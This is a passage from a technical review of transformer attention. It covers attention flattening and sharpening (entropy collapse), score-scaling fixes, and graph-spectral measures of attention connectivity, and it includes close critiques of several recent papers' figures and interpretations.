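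| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The second row shows results after the researchers tried to counter the flattening by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1, which widens the gaps between them. They chose the temperature for each row of attention weights from its entropy. The gains on the larger sets were statistically significant but small. One likely reason is that larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, and the head sometimes gives the top score to the wrong one. Sharpening cannot correct a wrong ranking and may make the error worse. The fall in accuracy therefore probably reflects ranking errors as well as flattening.

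The repair helped more in Gemma 2B, which was fine-tuned on thirty algorithmic tasks such as sorting. Adding it only after training did not work well, because a number in these tasks often takes up several tokens, and a head that focuses on one token misses the rest. Performance improved on nearly all the tasks when the model could adjust to the new temperature during fine-tuning.

### Raising scores with length

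If the required lead grows with $\ln n$, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by something that grows with $\ln n$. Nakanishi first let training choose the multiplier. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate value for each context size up to 1,024 tokens, and the values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax builds this in:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{(s \ln n)\, s_{im}}}$$

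Here $n$ is the number of visible tokens and $s$, without indices, is a learned parameter of each head. In long contexts, the largest weight approaches 1 if the top score leads the runner-up by more than $1/s$, and 0 if all the scores lie within $1/s$ of each other. So a head can still spread its attention, but only when its scores are close together.

Nakanishi tested this by having models find a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. With Scalable-Softmax, the model found the number with high accuracy even at about ten times the training length. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, and at 8,000 tokens even the heads that attended to the number most gave it almost no weight. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattening. To extend the context, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position scheme by a factor of 50 without further training, and this change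 alone hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. Switching a trained model to Scalable-Softmax helped less than training with it from the start.

Several long-context methods already scale scores in a similar way. Qwen and SWAN-GPT use a factor proportional to $\log n$, and YaRN uses $(\log n)^2$, according to *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Lin and colleagues investigate which rate is right using a model simple enough to solve. Every token vector has length 1, and any two different tokens have the same similarity $ρ$, between 0 and 1. Attention scores are these similarities multiplied by $γ \ln n$. After exponentiation, a token's score with itself becomes $n^{γ}$, while its scores with all the others add up to about $n^{1+γρ}$.

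Which term dominates depends on whether $γ$ is below or above $1/(1-ρ)$, which is 2 when $ρ = 0.5$. Below this threshold, each token attends almost evenly to everything, and all tokens receive the same average. Above it, each token attends to itself and the head changes nothing. Neither outcome is useful, but when the similarities vary, there can be an intermediate range of $γ$ where each token attends to the few tokens most similar to it.

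Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rates. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) place the keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and multiply the scores by a factor $β$. A head can then separate the best match from keys that score about $1/β$ lower, but hardly from keys with closer scores. The keys it cannot separate lie within a distance of about $β^{-1/2}$ of the query, and their expected number is proportional to $n\,β^{-(d-1)/2}$. To keep that number constant as the context length $n$ grows, $β$ must grow like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. If $β$ grows faster, the head eventually attends only to the nearest key, and if it grows more slowly, the head averages over more and more keys.

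These rates differ widely in practice. Going from 1,000 to a million tokens doubles $\log n$. In the sphere model, the same increase requires a factor 32 times as large in 5 dimensions but only 1.1 times as large in 128. The figure for 128 dimensions is an extrapolation, because the result holds for a fixed dimension and very long contexts, and a million tokens is not many in 128 dimensions. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the rate is $\sqrt{\log n}$. Bruno and colleagues argue that these results do not conflict, because the right rate depends on how many strong competitors appear as the context grows. So no single length correction is right for every head, and a logarithmic factor is only a reasonable default.

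An attention map without any prominent token can still come from a highly selective head. In their analysis, this happens when $β$ keeps growing but more slowly than the critical rate. Every weight then goes to zero, but the head's output approaches what it would get from a key identical to the query, because the head is averaging over many keys, nearly all of them close matches.

### Entropy collapse

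In training, the problem is usually that attention becomes too sharp. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked average row entropy while training models for images, speech, translation and text. Very low entropy tended to coincide with slow convergence, an oscillating loss or complete divergence. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, entropy fell to nearly zero in all layers and training diverged. They called this drop "entropy collapse".

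The cause they propose is growth in the query and key matrices. Larger matrices produce larger scores and so allow larger differences between them. They proved a lower limit on row entropy, which can be written in terms of $Δ$, here with natural logarithms:

$$H_i \ge \ln\!\left(1+(n-1)e^{-Δ}\right) + \frac{Δ\,(n-1)e^{-Δ}}{1+(n-1)e^{-Δ}}, \qquad Δ = σ\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

The quantity $σ$ combines the size of the token vectors with the spectral norm of the combined query-key matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one token leads all the others by $Δ$, as in the first table. Long contexts increase $n$ while $Δ$ stays bounded, and entropy collapse happens when $Δ$ grows at a fixed $n$. For 100 tokens, raising $Δ$ from 5 to 10 lowers the limit from 3.62 bits to 0.07. Because this is only a lower limit,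 a large spectral norm allows very sharp attention but doesn't force it.

To test whether sharp attention causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention scores of a vision transformer by ten partway through training. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, this made entropy drop to nearly zero and the curvature of the loss rise beyond the level at which the optimiser remains stable, and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy dropped less and the model recovered, though with lower final accuracy. The experiment shows that a sudden increase in scores can destabilise training, but it is weaker evidence that low entropy itself is the cause, since larger scores also change the gradients.

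Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{γ}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$ and $γ$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The division removes the matrix's own scale, so that $γ$ alone controls it. This matters because updates from Adam, a widely used optimiser, can have a spectral norm that grows with the square root of the matrix's width, which lets large matrices grow quickly. The reparameterised model can still represent everything the original could, but its scale changes more smoothly.

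In a test of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, ordinary vision transformers diverged in seven. With σReparam, all eight converged, with an average ImageNet accuracy of 81.4 percent. In a separate comparison, σReparam reached 82.2 percent, while a version that fixed the spectral norm at 1 reached 69.8 percent. The fixed version trained for somewhat fewer epochs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models need to be able to increase their scores. σReparam seems to help by making that growth gradual.

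More recent language models often limit the scores themselves. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a fixed length before taking their dot product. Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) use it, including the two whose entropy profiles appeared in the previous section. If the fixed length is $\sqrt{d_k}$, all scores lie between $-\sqrt{d_k}$ and $\sqrt{d_k}$. For keys with 128 entries, two scores can then differ by at most 22.6, although learned scaling factors can widen the range. When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), it instead shrank a head's query and key weight matrices whenever that head's largest score exceeded 100, to bring the score back down.

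Limiting the scores to prevent excessive sharpness could in principle make flattening worse, because it also limits the gap $Δ$. This is a minor concern at present context lengths, since a gap of 22.6 is still enough to give one token half of the weight among more than six billion. The gaps that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma were mostly far smaller, so the gaps that heads learn restrict sharpness more than the limit on scores does.

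### Falling entropy as a sign of learning

Entropy also falls when training goes well. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to read 16 random bits and output 16 more. Each output bit was the parity of three particular input bits, so it was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The model had to learn which three inputs mattered for each output.

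The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model learned another output bit. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads also fell sharply as their attention for that output bit shifted from roughly uniform to the correct input positions. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the main obstacle had been finding where to attend.

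Parity tests integration because the answer depends on all three bits together. Knowing only one or two of them gives no information about the answer. The model became able to combine the bits as its attention narrowed. Before that, it attended broadly to the three relevant bits and 13 irrelevant ones, and could not use the relevant ones.

Baherwani and colleagues averaged the attention weights over a batch of inputs before calculating entropy. This works here because the correct positions are the same for every input. A head that attended sharply to a different token in each input would look flat after averaging.

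They saw a similar change in the Pythia language models. When a model became able to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, some of its heads changed from roughly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns. Copying the new attention maps of the 16 most influential heads into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. A fall in entropy therefore suggests learning if loss on a specific task drops at the same time, or entropy collapse if the loss oscillates while scores grow rapidly.

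### Can a head avoid both problems?

Very flat attention can contribute to rank collapse, in which repeated mixing makes all token vectors alike, while very sharp attention can destabilise training. Although advice about the two problems seems to conflict, Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) argue in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* that the query-key matrix protects against both when its eigenvalues are all close to the same non-zero value. For a symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or flips vectors along certain directions. When they are nearly equal, the matrix acts almost like multiplication by a single number, and the head scores tokens by how similar their vectors are.

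The argument uses two known bounds. A larger average eigenvalue slows rank collapse, and a smaller overall scale keeps the lower limit on entropy high. One can satisfy both by keeping the average away from zero and reducing the variation around it. (One step of the derivation requires the matrix's trace to be at least as large as its spectral norm. That holds if all eigenvalues have the same sign, but not for every symmetric matrix.)

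When Bao and colleagues conclude that attention "localises" under these conditions, they mean that only a few tokens are likely to fall on the sloping part of softmax, which they approximate by straight-line segments. On the sloping part, a change in a token's score still affects the head. This definition does not use the attention weights, so localised attention can have high row entropy in their theory. That would be a contradiction if "localised" meant that a few tokens received most of the weight.

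They tested the idea on a one-layer, one-head language model with 64-token inputs by adding a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues towards the proposed pattern. Stronger penalties were associated with higher entropy and better predictions. This supports the recommendation for small models. However, the theory assumes that token vectors follow a random walk, and its formal results mostly concern a single layer. The researchers say it is still unclear why localisation improves performance.

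### What "attention collapse" refers to

Different authors use the word "collapse" for opposite patterns, which adds to the confusion. *DeepViT* (2021) uses it in a third sense, to describe how the attention maps of successive layers become increasingly alike in deep vision transformers.

| Work | What collapses | Pattern in the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Row entropy, towards zero | Very sharp rows |
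| Chen, Lin and colleagues | Attention scores, towards uniformity | Very flat rows |
| Bruno and colleagues | Attention, onto the single closest key | One very sharp row |
| Bao and colleagues | Either token diversity or row entropy | Flat or sharp |
| *DeepViT* | Differences between layers | Similar maps, whether flat or sharp |

Detecting the collapse that *DeepViT* describes requires comparing attention maps from different layers. Row entropy cannot detect it, because maps that are identical in every layer can have any entropy from 0 to the maximum.

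## Measuring connectivity by treating attention as a graph

Row entropy describes one token's attention at a time. It can show that every token attends to a single other token, but not whether those links connect the whole text or leave it in separate pieces. To study the whole attention map, researchers treat it as a graph in which each token is a node and the attention weight between two tokens is the strength of their link. Graph theory offers measures of how well the nodes are connected. Algebraic connectivity, the measure researchers most often read as a sign of integration, gives uniform attention and a perfect sink the same score in a causal model.

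### From map to number

Noël (2026), in *Spectral Archaeology*, applies the method to twelve language models and ten languages. It starts from the attention map $A^{(h)}$ of each head in a layer. Links in this kind of graph have no direction, so the first step averages the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ with the weight that $j$ gives to $i$. The second step averages the results over the layer's $H$ heads:

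$$W = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{2}\left(A^{(h)} + (A^{(h)})^{\top}\right)$$

Under the causal mask, one of the two weights is always zero when the tokens differ, so a link has half the strength of the attention weight behind it. (Noël weights each head by its total attention. Since every row of a map sums to 1, all heads have the same total, and the outcome is a plain average.)

The degree $d_i$ of a token is the combined strength of its links to other tokens. The Laplacian $L$ is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and the negative link strengths everywhere else:

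$$L_{ii} = d_i = \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}, \qquad L_{ij} = -W_{ij} \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

Attention that a token gives to itself drops out. For $N$ tokens, the Laplacian has $N$ eigenvalues, which together make up the graph's spectrum. The smallest, $λ_1$, is always 0. The second-smallest, $λ_2$, is the algebraic connectivity, or Fiedler value, after the mathematician Miroslav Fiedler:

$$λ_2 = \min_{x} \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i x_i = 0, \ \sum_i x_i^2 = 1$$

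The formula assigns each token a number $x_i$ and adds a penalty whenever linked tokens have different numbers. If the graph falls into two separate parts, one part can have a positive number and the other a negative one without any penalty, so $λ_2$ is 0. If strong links run across every division of the graph, any assignment has a large penalty and $λ_2$ is high.

Spectral entropy uses all the eigenvalues. Dividing each by their sum gives shares, and the entropy of these shares is

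$$H_L = -\sum_{i} \hatλ_i \log_2 \hatλ_i, \qquad \hatλ_i = \frac{λ_i}{\sum_j λ_j}$$

Its maximum is $\log_2(N-1)$, which requires all the eigenvalues except $λ_1$ to be equal.

In a perfect sink with eight tokens, seven tokens attend only to token 1, so the only links are the seven between token 1 and the others, each of strength 0.5. Assigning $+1$ to token 2, $-1$ to token 3 and 0 to the rest gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, and there are six independent eigenvectors of this kind. The remaining eigenvalues are 0 and 4, so the algebraic connectivity is 0.5. Each of the six equal eigenvalues has a share of 1/14 and the largest has a share of 4/7, which gives a spectral entropy of 2.09 bits.

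### The reference patterns as graphs

The same calculation for the four reference patterns gives the values below. The last column repeats it after deleting token 1 and its links.

| Head | $λ_2$ | Spectral entropy (bits) | $λ_2$ without token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.500 | 2.76 | 0.438 |
| Perfect sink | 0.500 | 2.09 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 0.076 | 2.44 | 0.099 |
| Content-selecting head | 0.164 | 2.39 | 0 |

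The two heads that select nothing have far higher algebraic connectivity ($λ_2$) than the two that move particular information to particular places. Uniform attention and the sink both have a $λ_2$ of exactly 0.5, regardless of the number of tokens.

The sink scores so well because symmetrising discards direction. The sink's graph connects token 7 to token 8 through token 1, even though no information can travel that way, because token 1 receives no information from later tokens.

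Under uniform attention, the graph is most weakly connected at the last token. No other token can attend to it, so its only links come from its own attention to earlier tokens, and separating it from the rest means removing little attention weight. Uniform attention therefore ties with the perfect sink because of the causal mask. In a model whose tokens attend in both directions, uniform attention has a $λ_2$ of 1, while the perfect sink still has 0.5.

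The previous-token head forms a chain, which splits in two if one link is cut. Its $λ_2$ is $1-\cos(π/N)$, which falls roughly as the inverse square of the length $N$. It drops from 0.19 for five tokens to 0.076 for eight and 0.002 for fifty, even though the head does the same thing at each length.

Deleting the sink before computing $λ_2$ distinguishes sink attention from uniform attention, but it also reduces the content-selecting head's $λ_2$ to 0. In the example text, tokens 2 and 4 are linked only to the start marker, which the head attends to when it finds no match. Without that marker they have no links, and a single isolated token is enough to bring $λ_2$ down to 0. A head that selects content at only some positions therefore gets the same $λ_2$ as one that attends to the start marker at every position.

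Averaging over heads can also hide what individual heads do. The $λ_2$ of an averaged graph is never lower than the average of the individual values. In a layer with 31 perfect sinks and one previous-token head, it must be at least 0.487 for the eight-token text, so the previous-token head has little effect on it. Heads whose own graphs are disconnected can add up to a connected layer, so a high value for a layer does not mean that any of its heads connects the text.

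### Can spectral entropy tell structure from uniformity?

Noël's *Spectral Archaeology* uses spectral entropy to distinguish two causes of high connectivity (high $λ_2$). Low entropy means structured integration, in which the model connects tokens that all carry meaning. High entropy means degenerate uniformity, or "panic mode", in which the model connects everything because it lacks information to guide its attention.

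The rule correctly classifies uniform attention, whose entropy of 2.76 bits is close to the maximum of 2.81. But the perfect sink has the same $λ_2$ and much lower entropy, so the rule misclassifies it as structured integration.

No causal attention graph with a $λ_2$ of 0.5 or more has lower spectral entropy than the perfect sink. The $N-1$ eigenvalues other than $λ_1$ are all at least as large as $λ_2$. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the total attention that tokens give to others, which is at most $N-1$ because the first token can attend only to itself. If $λ_2$ must be at least 0.5, entropy is lowest when all but one of these $N-1$ eigenvalues are exactly 0.5 and the last equals the remainder, $N/2$. The perfect sink has exactly these eigenvalues, so under the rule it is the clearest possible case of structured integration.

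The same reasoning suggests that low entropy and high connectivity together usually indicate a hub, a token that receives a large amount of attention. The combination requires a few eigenvalues to be much larger than the rest. The largest eigenvalue is at most twice the largest degree, so a very large eigenvalue requires a token with a large degree. The attention a token gives adds at most 0.5 to its degree, so a very large degree must come from attention received. The hub might hold useful information, but the spectrum cannot show that because it does not depend on the value vectors.

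The evidence for the rule in *Spectral Archaeology* consists of five cases from two of Microsoft's Phi models:

| Language and model | Spectral entropy | $λ_2$ | Noël's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| English in Phi-2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | Competent |
| Russian in Phi-2 | 1.19 | 0.87 | Panicking |
| English in Phi-4 | 0.96 | 0.28 | Modular |
| Japanese in Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Structured |
| Chinese in Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Structured |

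Noël calls the contrast between Phi-2's Russian and Phi-4's Japanese decisive, but the readings in the last column come from the rule itself, so they can't test it. A test would need cases where the right answer is known in advance, such as a layer deliberately given uniform weights. The paper describes stress tests using random characters, repeated words and other noise, with 100 samples of each kind, but gives no results for them.

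The first row also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, Noël gives Phi-2's $λ_2$ for English as 0.20 to 0.30 and concludes that the model processes English in a fragmented way. In the first row, the value is 0.94 and Noël concludes that the model is competent.

Differences in length could also contribute to the contrast, because the maximum spectral entropy grows with the number of tokens. If Phi-2's tokenizer splits Russian sentences into more tokens than English ones, as tokenizers built mainly for English tend to do, the model's entropy would be higher on Russian even for the same kind of attention.

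### Reported values above the theoretical limit

A more basic difficulty is that several of these figures do not fit the formulas. Under the causal mask, the last token has only the links that come from its own attention, so its degree is at most 0.5. Assign it the number $1-1/N$ and every other token $-1/N$. The numbers add up to 0, their squares add up to $(N-1)/N$, and the cost is simply the last token's degree. After rescaling so that the squares add up to 1, this gives

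$$λ_2 \le \frac{N}{N-1}\,d_N \le \frac{N}{2(N-1)}$$

The limit is 0.75 for three tokens, 0.571 for eight and 0.51 for fifty, and averaging over heads does not raise it. Yet *Spectral Archaeology* reports typical values of 0.80 for Llama models, 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.90 for Phi-3. Under the paper's definition of the Laplacian, only a two-token text can have a value of 0.90.

Noël may have used a different normalisation. The symmetric normalised Laplacian divides each link by the square root of the product of the two tokens' degrees, and its $λ_2$ can reach 1 or slightly more. In the eight-token example, $λ_2$ is 1.00 for the perfect sink. For uniform attention, it is 0.58 if a token's attention to itself counts towards its degree and 0.97 if it does not. Values of 0.8 to 0.9 would then be unremarkable, but the sink would rank as better connected than every alternative considered here,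 although uniform attention would come close if self-attention were excluded.

The paper's robustness check makes this explanation less certain. Noël reports that using normalised Laplacians changed the size of the effects only within the margin of error, but for the sink, normalisation doubles $λ_2$. The code is public, so others can check which version produced the figures.

Normalisation would not explain the spectral entropies of 0.84 and 0.86 in the table. For eight tokens, a $λ_2$ of 0.84 implies a spectral entropy above 2.5 bits with either Laplacian, or about 1.8 with natural logarithms. Noël's other paper uses the name "spectral entropy" for a different quantity, which may be what the table contains.

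### A drop in connectivity for passive sentences

The main finding of *Spectral Archaeology* comes from comparing sentences within one model, so it may hold even if the scale of $λ_2$ is wrong. In Phi-3-mini, active English sentences had a $λ_2$ of about 0.90 in the early layers. For passive sentences, it was 0.14 in layer 2 and 0.08 in layer 3, and it recovered by layer 6. The average drop over layers 2 to 5 was 0.62. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost the same drop, 0.64. In the other nine languages, $λ_2$ changed little in these two models, apart from a drop of 0.13 for Arabic in Phi-3.5-mini. In the six models from other families, it changed by no more than 0.05 in any language.

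Noël attributes the drop to a shift in training data from code to conversation. Within the Phi family, the drop appears in only one generation, and not in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 or Phi-4. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the generations also differ in other ways, and Noël did not train any models to isolate the effect of the data.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. In a robustness check on Phi-3, the mean drop was only 0.18 for standard passive sentences, 0.13 for sentences padded with adjectives and 0.24 for sentences with an added clause. The paper's methods section lists 200 sentence pairs per language, but an appendix lists 20. The paper describes the pairs as matched for meaning and length, but its example pairs a five-word sentence about an author translating an account with an eight-word one about an electrician evaluating it. For a head that attends to the previous token,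 going from five tokens to eight would by itself lower $λ_2$ by 60 percent. Length cannot explain why only the Phi-3 models react so strongly, but it could enlarge the effect in any layer where attention is mostly local.

Even if the finding holds, it may not show a breakdown of integration, as Noël concludes, with tokens attending to their neighbours when they should be drawing on the whole sentence. The reference patterns allow a less dramatic reading, in which heads leave the sink and start attending to the previous token. For eight tokens, that switch lowers $λ_2$ from 0.5 to 0.076, although the heads now carry more information between tokens. The average attention entropy in layer 2 also fell from 1.13 to 0.25, so the passive sentences produced more concentrated attention, which fits a switch to one preferred neighbour. Distinguishing the two readings would require showing where each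 head's weight went.

Noël also looked for a link with behaviour by correlating each model's change in connectivity across the ten languages with a measure of how much harder the passive sentences were for that model. The correlation was $-0.976$ for Phi-3, $-0.627$ for Qwen2.5-7B and $-0.143$ for Llama-3.2-3B. English largely determines the Phi-3 figure, because the other nine languages had almost no change in connectivity.

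An intervention gives more direct evidence. Noël took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for active and passive sentences and added part of it in layer 2 while the model read passive sentences. If low connectivity made them hard, restoring it should help most in the model that had lost it.

| Model | Lost connectivity recovered | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Improvement |
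|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 36.2% | 38.41 | 34.75 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.4% | 113.02 | 90.93 | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3% | 130.98 | 95.93 | 26.8% |

Prediction improved most where connectivity hardly changed. Noël concludes that the intervention repairs a defect in Phi-3 and strengthens healthy processing in the other two models. That is possible, but the results fit equally well if the added vector helps for reasons unrelated to $λ_2$. When Noël instead prompted Phi-3 to reason step by step, connectivity on an example sentence fell to about 0.02 and the model still predicted well.

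A further experiment shows that $λ_2$ depends strongly on how a text is written. Noël gave Phi-4 the same 30 Japanese sentences in Japanese script and in Latin letters, along with English translations. The average $λ_2$ was 0.78 for Japanese script and 0.25 for both Latin letters and English. Noël infers that the model integrates more globally when each token carries more meaning. At the least, the result means that differences in $λ_2$ between languages can come from script and tokenisation rather than from how well the model handles the content.

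### Separating valid proofs from invalid ones

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses the same graphs for a more practical purpose, to judge whether a mathematical proof is sound. The paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, covers seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read 454 proofs of competition problems, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Initially, 154 proofs were valid and written by people, and 300 were invalid and written by language models.

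Besides $λ_2$, Noël computed several measures that combine the graph with the tokens' vectors. Let $u_m$ be the eigenvector that belongs to $λ_m$, and let $X$ be the table of token vectors. The share of the vectors' energy that falls on this eigenvector is

$$p_m = \frac{\lVert u_m^{\top} X \rVert^2}{\sum_r \lVert u_r^{\top} X \rVert^2}$$

Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues vary more quickly between linked tokens. The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of energy in the upper half of the spectrum. A smoothness score measures how similar linked tokens are. Spectral entropy in this paper is the entropy of the shares $p_m$, so it depends on the token vectors as well as on attention, unlike the spectral entropy defined above.

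Noël measures the difference between valid and invalid proofs with Cohen's $d$, the distance between two group averages in standard deviations, for which 0.8 already counts as large. The best measure in each model reached at least 2.09, and smoothness in layer 25 of Phi-3.5-mini reached 3.30. A single threshold, tuned on all the data, classified 85.9 to 95.6 percent of the proofs correctly. When Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold using separate data, accuracy was 82.8 to 85.9 percent, compared with about 57 percent for always answering "invalid".

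People wrote all the originally valid proofs and models wrote all the invalid ones, so the measures may be detecting authorship. Two further results strengthen that suspicion. In Llama-3.2-1B, $λ_2$ separated the groups best in the first layer, with averages of 0.536 and 0.412 and a $d$ of 3.02. Attention scores in that layer depend only on the individual tokens and their positions, since no earlier layer has combined information across tokens, so the difference must come largely from vocabulary, length and layout. In Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ was 6.69 for proofs with a single step and fell steadily to 1.31 for proofs with seven steps or more. If the measures tracked the coherence of an argument, they would probably not work best on the proofs with the least argument to follow.

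Noël ran two controls. The first used only model-written proofs and compared 16 flawed ones with 16 that Lean had rejected for technical reasons but that were judged correct. Only the final-layer $λ_2$ differed significantly, with a $d$ of 1.30, and the 16 proofs judged correct came from a group that the spectral method had itself flagged as valid. The second, cleaner control compared 40 intact human proofs with versions that Noël had damaged by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damage raised the final layer's high-frequency energy ratio from 0.331 to 0.378, with a $d$ of 1.10, and lowered $λ_2$ from 0.547 to 0.530, with a $d$ of 0.90. With authorship held constant, the effect is about a third of the headline figure, and part of it may be due to length, since deleting steps also shortens a proof.

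The labels raise a similar concern. When the method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël inspected the proof and often relabelled it as valid. This added 33 to 51 valid proofs, depending on the model, so a proof's label depends partly on which model's attention was used to classify it. Correcting disagreements in only one direction is also bound to raise the measured accuracy. Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and found that 13.7 percent were incomplete, with the model writing that it had failed.

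The effect was much weaker on informal mathematics. When Llama-3.2-1B processed 227 worked solutions written in ordinary language, the best measure, $λ_2$ in layer 14, gave a $d$ of 0.78. Accuracy was 77.1 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for always choosing the more common answer. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, accuracy was 68.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The method may still be useful for formal proofs, regardless of what it measures. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 attempts per problem, and selecting one by high-frequency energy ratio gave a correct proof for 34.2 percent of problems. Selecting by the model's own probabilities gave 29.8 percent, and random selection gave 22.4 percent.

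The measures are harder to use as evidence about integration. Noël says that valid proofs have higher spectral entropy because the model "distributes attention more uniformly", whereas *Spectral Archaeology* treats high entropy as a sign of degenerate attention. The data do not consistently support either reading. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy two layers later (3.03 against 2.44). Some smoothness scores in the tables are above 1 and others below 0, although the definition allows only values from 0 to 1. The largest effect in the paper, the 3.30 for Phi-3.5, is for smoothness.

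Some of the $λ_2$ values again exceed the limit, though by less. With causal attention, the average of 0.547 for valid proofs is impossible for a text of more than 11 tokens, and four fifths of the study's proofs have at least 50.

Noël cites a related use of graph spectra by Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), who detect hallucinations from spectral features of attention maps. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Success at this task shows that attention differs between true and false answers, but not that the features measure integration, because a detector can use any consistent difference, including a change in how much attention goes to a sink.

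One can also skip the symmetrising step and use a directed Laplacian, the simplest of which is the identity matrix minus the attention map. In a causal model, all entries of this matrix above the diagonal are zero, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, $1-A_{ii}$. These depend only on how much attention each token gives to itself, so the perfect sink and the previous-token head have the same eigenvalues.

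### Thresholds and hubs

Another way to build the graph is to discard links below a threshold and give the rest equal weight. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) did this in *What are you sinking?*, using seven thresholds between 0.001 and 0.2 on 500 Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. They propose that attention sinks act as reference points from which a model measures the relations between all other tokens. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models have one reference point, usually the first token. Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 spread the role over several tokens, and BERT and its relatives use the beginning and end of the text.

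To support this account, they compared $λ_2$ with degree centralisation, which is high when a few tokens have most of the links. With a threshold of 0.001, the two had a correlation of $-0.95$ across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model is organised around a single hub.

However, one would expect a negative correlation from the construction. If every surviving link counts as 1, eight tokens that are all linked to one another have a $λ_2$ of 8 and no centralisation, while eight tokens linked only through a hub have a $λ_2$ of 1 and the highest possible centralisation. Layers between these extremes will tend to lose connectivity as they become more centralised, regardless of what the hub does.

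Discarding the strengths distinguishes uniform attention from a perfect sink, which weighted $λ_2$ cannot do, but it makes the result depend on the threshold. Suppose a head attends over eight tokens, and every token after the first gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1 and divides the rest equally among the other tokens it may attend to, including itself. At a threshold of 0.02, every pair of tokens is linked and $λ_2$ is 8. At 0.2, only the links to token 1 remain and $λ_2$ is 1. Both thresholds are among the seven that Ruscio and colleagues used.

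Their results vary in just this way:

| Model | Correlation at threshold 0.001 | Correlation at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.95 | +0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.46 | +0.61 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | +0.32 | −0.33 |

The researchers describe a change in the correlation from negative to positive as a reliable sign that several tokens share the role of reference point, but Llama-3.2-3B, their example of a single reference point, shows the same change. At the higher threshold, most of its layers no longer form a connected graph, so the positive value is based on very little data. The strong negative correlation is also in doubt, because a second table gives $-0.48$ for the same model and threshold. An appendix on the Llama family gives about $-0.98$ for all four models tested.

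### Clustering, modularity and path length

Network science has other measures that might do better, and neuroscientists have long used them to describe how brain regions combine information. The clustering coefficient is the share of a node's neighbours that are also linked to each other. Modularity measures how well a graph divides into groups with many internal links:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)δ(c_i, c_j)$$

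Here $m$ is the total strength of all links, and $δ(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The second term in the brackets is the strength expected if links formed at random but each token kept its degree. Average path length and global efficiency describe how few and how strong the steps from one token to another are.

Clustering and modularity also miss some distinctions between the reference patterns. If links count only as present or absent, clustering is 1 for uniform attention and 0 for the other three heads, whose graphs contain no triangles. It therefore identifies uniform attention but doesn't distinguish a sink from a head that selects by content. Modularity doesn't distinguish uniform attention from the sink, because in both cases no division of the graph scores higher than the undivided graph, which scores 0. The previous-token head divides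 well into groups and scores 0.38, and the content-selecting head scores 0.28. Together the two measures separate uniform attention and the sink from each other and from the other two heads, so reporting both is better than relying on either. But a head hard-wired to attend to the same positions as the content-selecting head would still get identical scores.

*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application so far. It computed clustering, modularity, path length, efficiency and the spread of degrees for 62,480 heads from 151 language, vision and multimodal models, and compared the results with seven networks in the human brain. By these measures, most heads in language models closely resembled the brain networks. Vision models varied more, and those trained to recognise overall meaning came closer to the brain's higher-order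 networks than those trained to reconstruct missing details.

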